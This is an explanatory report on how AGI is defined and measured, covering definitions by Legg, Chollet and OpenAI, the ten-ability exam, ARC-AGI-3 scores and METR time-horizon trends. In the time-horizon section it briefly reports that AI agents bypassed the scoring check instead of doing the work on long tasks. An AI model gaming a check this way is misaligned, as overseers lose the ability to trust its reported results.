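# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is Near, and How Policy Documents Treat the Question

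## What "artificial general intelligence" means, and the terms policy uses instead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks. Definitions differ on which people it must match, on which tasks, and how reliably. Some researchers and company leaders expect AGI within a few years or think it is already here, while others dispute the date or doubt that the concept is useful. Most international texts and laws on AI use "AI systems", "general-purpose AI" or "frontier AI" instead of "AGI", and these terms cover different things.

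*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can stand in for it in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. A typical AI system of that time did one thing, such as play poker, and Legg wanted a name for the old dream of a machine that could do many. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalls that he meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon began using it for the machine itself and asking when AGI would arrive, so the term needed a definition. Goertzel's book, published in 2007, called for self-understanding, "autonomous self-control"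 and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Nearly all of today's leading definitions compare the machine with people, but Goertzel's did not.

"AGI is near" is neither true nor false until someone defines AGI. Forecasters who define it differently can give dates many years apart while expecting the same events. Legg says that when he talks to people whose timelines differ from his, he often finds that they are using the word differently, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

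### Four definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement. Some count mental abilities, others jobs or the speed of learning. These are different quantities, so more evidence about one does not settle the others.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. Its list of ten abilities includes general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, hearing and speed. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of a score from 0 to 100%, and only 100% is AGI. A machine that excels at physics but cannot remember what it learned yesterday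 therefore does not qualify. The standard is one educated person, not the combined expertise of all educated people, and it excludes specialized job skills and physical skills. The definition does not require a machine to set its own goals, but the paper does not state outright that answering prompts is enough. Aguilera Briones points out that a test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine, and this problem remains unresolved.

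OpenAI's Charter, the company's 2018 statement of its mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The comparison is with the people who do that work now. Autonomy is part of the definition, although Aguilera Briones treats it as merely implied, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's wording. It is less clear what would meet the definition, because the Charter does not specify how to divide work into occupations, how good or cheap the machine's work must be, or how much supervision it may need. The argument for a definition like this is that it measures what most people care about. One objection is that economic value is not a mental ability, since a machine can displace a worker because it is cheaper, and can match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the result.

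François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system picks up skills on tasks it was not prepared for. He rejects performance as the measure because a system's makers can prepare it to do well on a given task. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that ordinary people find easy and that reward neither memorization nor brute force. The human standard is an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, and the system is compared with that person by how much experience each needs. Chollet's definition does not require a system to choose its own goals, and it sets no pass mark for AGI. Critics object that the tests may measure a knack for one class of puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and that failing at something so easy for people shows a real gap.

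Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the mental tasks we would expect an ordinary person to do. He chose the typical person as the standard because a lower bar would admit machines that fail at things we expect of anyone, and a higher one would exclude many people. He uses the word "agent" but does not separately require autonomy. His test has two stages. The system first attempts thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. A team then has a month or more, with full access to the system's internals, to look for any mental task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the team finds none, the system passes for practical purposes. Legg reserves "full AGI" for a machine that covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new physics and composing great symphonies. His much-quoted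 forecast for 2028 concerns only minimal AGI.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks this bar is too convenient. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he responds to a version that Legg posted online, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", and calls it a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts. Legg also used the typical person as his standard in an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, so he has been fairly consistent on that point. But "virtually all" allows exceptions, unlike the two-stage test. Marcus himself is one of 33 co-authors who endorsed the educated adult as the standard.

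Even within one company, the human standard for AGI varies. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) that the institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Legg helps direct, opened in September 2026 with an essay defining AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is much closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI.

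### Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Aguilera Briones's paper, which dates from June 2026, offers a procedure for this situation. It does not add another definition. It rates existing ones for a particular job, which is to let independent judges settle in public whether a given system is AGI. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five points:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test;
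- whether the definition demands breadth that a claimant cannot choose after seeing the results;
- whether it takes a clear position on autonomy;
- whether it names its standard of comparison precisely;
- whether the same rule gives comparable results over time.

There is no total. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, which outsiders can check it, and who may change the rule.

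Aguilera Briones then applies the procedure to a "strong claim" common between 2023 and 2025, that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only if AGI means superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under the ten-ability definition, Chollet's definition, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scale that grades both how well and how broadly a system performs. It is indeterminate under OpenAI's definition, because nobody had shown that machines could replace workers across most of the economy.

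The weak point is the phrase "well-educated adult". It sounds like the standard that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which requires a machine to match such a person at everything, but the word "many" reduces the requirement to a list of tasks that the claimant picks. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can judge the claim in public until its supporters say which people, which tasks and whose certificate they mean, not that the claim is false. Supporters can answer that the strict definitions set the bar absurdly high for a machine that already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do. That is a fair argument for choosing a different definition, but it is not evidence about the machine.

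One limit of the paper is that a single author chose and scored the definitions, and no second judge has checked the scores. The choice of purpose also matters, because a definition meant to trigger safety measures early could reasonably allow false alarms that would be unacceptable in one used for a public verdict. The evidence about AI systems comes from 2024 and 2025, which is old for this field.

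### One model, three verdicts

Claims about a newer model also depend on how AGI is defined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, notes that neither gave a definition or a test.

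Astra comes close to meeting Chollet's definition of AGI. The third version of his test puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

It is not yet settled whether Astra meets the Charter's definition. OpenAI has published strong results for the model in software engineering, computer use and professional work, but these results are on sets of tasks and do not establish that it could take over most jobs without close supervision.

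Astra does not currently qualify as AGI under Legg's definition. The DeepMind Institute's essay, published days after Huang's remark, says that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, and under Legg's rule one such failure is enough to disqualify a system. Legg also told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The essay discusses current systems in general, not Astra in particular, so the conclusion about Astra relies on Legg's judgment. But the burden of proof is on those who claim a system is AGI, and the AGI Society found no direct test of Astra for several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

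Judgments about AGI also depend on exactly what is being evaluated. Astra's score on the ARC test went from middling to almost perfect when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues would count the better score, since they want to evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, but they admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Astra also can't be credited with producing OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, because the proof came from a stronger internal model and Astra only formalized and checked it.

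### Two senses of "general", and the policy terms

Part of the confusion between AGI and the vocabulary of policy comes from the two meanings of "general". A tool is general if people can use it for many purposes. A spreadsheet is general in this sense, though nobody thinks it is intelligent. A mind is general if it is capable in every area, so a serious gap anywhere counts against it. Current AI is very strong in some abilities and weak in others. In late 2025 Legg gave the example of models that spoke some 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, the way a person does in a new job. Such a model is general in the first sense but falls short in the second.

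The term "general-purpose AI" uses the first sense. It means AI that can competently do many different tasks, whether or not it matches humans, and it covers models already on the market. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bases a legal category on this idea.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The British government organized its 2023 AI Safety Summit around the term. Because the label is relative, a model can lose it when better ones appear, which makes the term hard to use in a rule that needs a fixed threshold. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, cites a precedent from the 1990s, when American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. The review also warns that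 courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as researchers do.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Legg describes it as a system with the generality of an AGI and abilities far beyond those of humans. He concedes that every precise definition he has tried has had significant problems.

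Any AGI would be general-purpose AI, since it would match people across a broad range of mental tasks, but most general-purpose AI is not AGI. A superintelligence would also be an AGI, though an AGI need not be superintelligent. The first AGI would presumably be a frontier model when it appeared, but might be outdated a few years later. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is advanced but belongs in none of these categories because it does only one kind of task.

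GPT-6 Astra was both a general-purpose model and a frontier model when it was released. A regulator who writes rules for either category can apply them to Astra without first choosing a definition of AGI, whether Chollet's, Legg's or OpenAI's.

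## Tests that score AI for general intelligence

Two of the definitions of AGI come with tests that give a model a numerical score. Hendrycks and colleagues designed an exam that covers ten abilities, while Chollet's ARC-AGI tests cover only the learning of unfamiliar tasks, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### An exam with ten parts

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a few abilities behind many test scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges these abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory come below it, and each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction or recalling a story. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals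 now follow this theory.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt these tests for AI. The paper divides the 10 points for each broad ability among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, a system can earn 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for adapting to a rule that nobody has stated. The paper describes the tasks with examples instead of setting fixed questions, and anyone can give the tasks to a system and judge the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the questions, but it also means two graders can reach different totals.

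The paper gives these scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
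| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a conversation yesterday was about | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
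| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 did best on skills that a model can learn from huge amounts of text. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. GPT-4 also scored zero there, and for on-the-spot reasoning, vision and hearing. GPT-5 got no points for some narrower skills either, which its totals don't show. These were avoiding invented facts, reasoning about images, holding sounds in mind, keeping a rhythm, and seven of the ten speed tests. The paper scores no model later than GPT-5, so 57% is a figure for 2025, not for current systems.

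The scores support Aguilera Briones's doubt about using human tests on machines. Psychologists can use short tests because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits, for example, usually manages other tasks that depend on working memory. GPT-5's scores suggest that machine abilities are not correlated in the same way, since it got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. GPT-5 can also handle much longer documents than GPT-4, but both got full marks for holding text in working memory, and the improvement appeared in the reading scores instead.

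The best defense of the exam is that many of its tasks matter regardless of what they show about an underlying ability. An assistant that cannot recall yesterday's conversation has a real limitation, even if the cause is nothing like that of human amnesia. This defense is weaker for some of the speed tests, such as drawing circles with a mouse.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. Drawing those circles earns 1 point, the same as adapting to an unstated rule. But changing the weights affects the total far less than changing the method of averaging. Leaving out speed raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%, and doubling the weight of memory storage at the expense of the other nine abilities lowers it to 51%.

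### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Adding up points treats abilities as interchangeable. A model that gains 5 points in mathematics and loses 5 in memory keeps the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage, and that the missing memory would severely limit it. They recommend reporting all ten scores next to the total. Their definition of AGI doesn't let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, since it requires 100%, but people may read a lower score such as 57% as more than halfway to AGI.

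A formula called the generalized mean makes the assumption explicit. For n scores, x_1 to x_n, it is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

where the exponent p sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1 this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0 the formula turns into the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest score counts.

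GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. Their product is zero, because one of them is zero, so the geometric mean is 0%. The same results put GPT-5 either more than halfway to AGI or nowhere at all. To see how much depends on the one zero, compare GPT-5 with an imaginary version that gets 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged:

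| Type of mean | p | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 57% | 60% |
| Between arithmetic and geometric | 0.5 | 49% | 57% |
| Geometric | 0 | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0% | 49% |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages M_p over every value of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single p. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati argues that general intelligence means being good enough at everything, because abilities depend on one another. Human reasoning relies on working memory, for example, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole.

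GPT-5's combined score of 24% depends mostly on one of the ten abilities, memory, rather than on the balance among them. The hypothetical GPT-5 with a modest memory would score about 54%. The combined score is less sensitive than the geometric mean to how zeros are handled. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from breaking down, and so reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is zero. A replacement a thousand times larger would have doubled that 16%. With a true zero, the combined score would still be about 22%.

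Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the model version. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

The geometric mean gives odd results for people too, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. A deaf adult might score zero for hearing, and therefore zero for general intelligence. Sight, writing and sign language can make up for much of the loss of hearing, so strengths clearly can offset some weaknesses. It is much more doubtful that they can offset an inability to form lasting memories, because people with severe amnesia usually need constant help. How far strengths can compensate depends on which ability is missing, and no single value of p can account for that.

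### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC-AGI series focuses almost entirely on adapting to an unstated rule, a skill worth one point out of a hundred in the exam by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the second version, and that at least two solved it. The common statement that humans score 100% therefore means that every puzzle was solved by some of the people who tried it, not that each person solved every puzzle they tried.

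The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it suspects that leading models had trained on very large numbers of them, whether or not their developers intended it. One clue was that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in the puzzle data to colors, although the testers had not told it which color each number stood for.

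The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and makes one move, by pressing one of a few keys, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, beginning with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that prior knowledge would help little. They also ran programs that made up to a million random moves, to check that a player could not get past the later levels by luck.

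The score depends on how many moves an AI needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and at first used the second-best human result on each level as the standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, and that the standard is now the median number of moves among people who completed the level. Those who failed are not counted, so the standard reflects slightly better play than an ordinary person's. Scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

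Results also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" uses the company's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations. At the launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) put the score of leading AI at 0.26%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol managed 7.8%, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal those of December:

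| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | no score given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September runs cost $26,098 with the standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

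With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games. In its 2025 profile, GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to unstated rules, so Astra's result makes at least part of that profile look out of date as a description of current AI.

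The comparison favors the machine in one way, because only moves in the game count and a model can think for as long as it likes between them without lowering its score. People are still far ahead if efficiency includes energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a brain for a 90-minute session would cost less than a cent. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

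### Whether notes and tools count as memory

The harness explains only part of Astra's 99.9%, despite the title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar settings for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but tripling its score of 7.8% would still leave it below 24%. Most of the remaining difference between the two models' scores presumably comes from the newer model itself.

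Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI system can look more general than it is when it uses one ability to cover for the lack of another, which they call a "capability contortion". Their main example is a model that cannot store new experiences. It can instead keep a long record of recent events in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or search a database. They argue that the first method takes a lot of computation and fails when a task involves days or weeks of accumulated information, and that looking up facts is no substitute for learning from experience.

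The ARC results show that such substitutes can work very well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns the games without changing the underlying model. It tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, and saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and some reusable programs in files that it consults later. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 while running on a single graphics processor. The winners of the competition's prize for papers gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

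People also keep diaries and look things up, and they aren't considered less intelligent for it. It is reasonable to count an AI system's notes as part of the system when assessing what it can do, as Burnell and colleagues would, but the notes should not count when assessing whether the model itself learns as a person does.

Even on the generous view, GPT-5's zero for memory storage still stands, because the two tests cover different spans of time. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system remembers yesterday's conversation or a format the user explained earlier in the week. An ARC-AGI-3 game requires a player to remember what happened a few levels ago, and a person can finish most of the games within minutes.

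## How long a task AI can finish

The ARC-AGI-3 games are short, but paid work often consists of projects that take days or months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI system can finish, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. METR calls this length the system's time horizon. Time horizons have grown so steadily that people who expect AGI soon often cite them, as does a UN panel on AI.

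### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files contains a script, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

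METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. AI agents, meaning models with software that lets them use tools, then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task:

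p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates h and β from the agent's results. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

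The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. With natural logarithms, it equals h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance of finishing a task of about an hour and a half, and a 20% chance of finishing one of 40 hours.

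METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Completing many short jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon, because a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### From seconds to a working week

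The 2025 study covered 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes. Horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed about the same, but for models released since 2023 it came to 131 days, or a little over four months. For those released since 2024 it was only 89 days. The table shows some of these estimates, together with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives:

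| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

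The ranges widen because METR's set has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed on tasks longer than eight hours, because the agent had bypassed the scoring check instead of doing the work.

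After adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September implies a doubling every four months, close to the reported rate, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

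The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but an error that scales every model's horizon equally doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

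### How far away a working month is

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, 167 hours, as a milestone, partly because new employees often need about that long to start being useful. Reaching it from a horizon of 8 hours takes log₂(167/8), or about 4.4, doublings. That is about 18 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 31 months if it doubles every seven.

| Starting point and target | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
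|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours to 167 hours, 50% success | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 8 hours to 167 hours, 50% success | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| 1 hour to 167 hours, 50% success | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| 8 hours at 50% success to 167 hours at 80% | 6.7 | 27 months | 47 months |

If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings and delays the date when AI can finish a month-long work task by 9 to 16 months. Uncertainty about the starting point matters as much. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the doubling time is exactly four months, that date could fall 5 to 20 months after the model's release.

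GPT-6 Astra's horizon was a working week in September 2026. If the trend continues from there, the horizon would reach a month at 50% success between May and November 2027, and at 80% success between March 2028 and April 2029. The original study's central estimate for a month at 50% success was mid-2029. Cotra, who works at METR, also expected slower growth. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a fairly likely range of 15 to 40. Astra reached the top of that range in September.

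*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the line to a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes another 3.6 doublings, but describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace products. Its error bands show how much the line depends on which models are included in the fit, but they leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

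### From software to other work

The argument that this trend leads to AGI soon draws on an idea from the researcher Richard Ngo, whom Kwa and colleagues cite. Ngo suggested that an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people at tasks they had a month to do would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. If horizons will reach a month in a year or two, such an AI might be close. But Kwa and colleagues note that their forecast covers only software and research tasks. The argument works only if the trend continues and also holds for other kinds of work, messier tasks and dependable performance.

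Some evidence suggests that the trend holds outside software. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons were very different, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If a domain's horizon is 100 times shorter than software's and grows at the same rate, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That is about two years if horizons double every four months, and almost four years if they double every seven. Such a lag would delay AGI but not rule it out. It matters more under a strict definition like Legg's, which allows no gaps, because AGI would then have to wait for the slowest domain.

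Growth may also be slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, but success is harder to reward in tasks such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet the same article says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These two accounts are hard to reconcile, but models do seem to be getting better at designing tests, from a low starting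 point.

### From tidy tasks to messy ones

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and unstated goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of these tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that progress is confined to tidy tasks, although even the messier tasks were tidy enough for a program to score.

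How long a task takes a person also depends on their background knowledge. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software, and the AI's results were in line with the contractors' times. So an 8-hour horizon may correspond to work that an experienced employee does in 30 to 90 minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is much larger for real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their companies. At 80% success, his extrapolated horizon for the best models of September 2026 is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Growing from 12 minutes to a working month would take 9.7 doublings, or three to six years at METR's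 growth rates. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

Part of this gap comes from Naam's starting figure. If Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, the usual ratio gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. Critics of Naam also point out that employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no system could reach 80% success at any length. METR avoids this problem by checking its tasks. But impossible requests don't explain why real-world horizons would grow more slowly, though four months is too short to establish a trend. Naam's doubts fit other workplace evidence, such as Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), in which none of six models met the standard that the research group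 Epoch AI sets for an employee.

### From half the time to nearly every time

A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, and a second attempt won't necessarily fix a failure. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who doesn't know in advance which tasks the model can do has to check all of its work.

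Requiring very high reliability would make horizons much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the agent's 50% horizon. If that horizon is 8 hours, the model gives a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR's logistic curve gives about 2 minutes if the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon. Both figures are calculated from formulas because METR has too few tasks to measure success at 99%.

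One reply is that people aren't dependable by this standard either. In the 2025 study, only about half of the human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558), and METR timed only the successes. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. This reply weakens the objection for one-off projects, where a skilled stranger might also fail. It has less force for ordinary jobs, where people do familiar work and usually notice when they are stuck.

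### Whether the growth will continue

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, and that beyond this range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made growth in those years look faster than it was. But this can't explain the later growth from one hour with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 5.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months.

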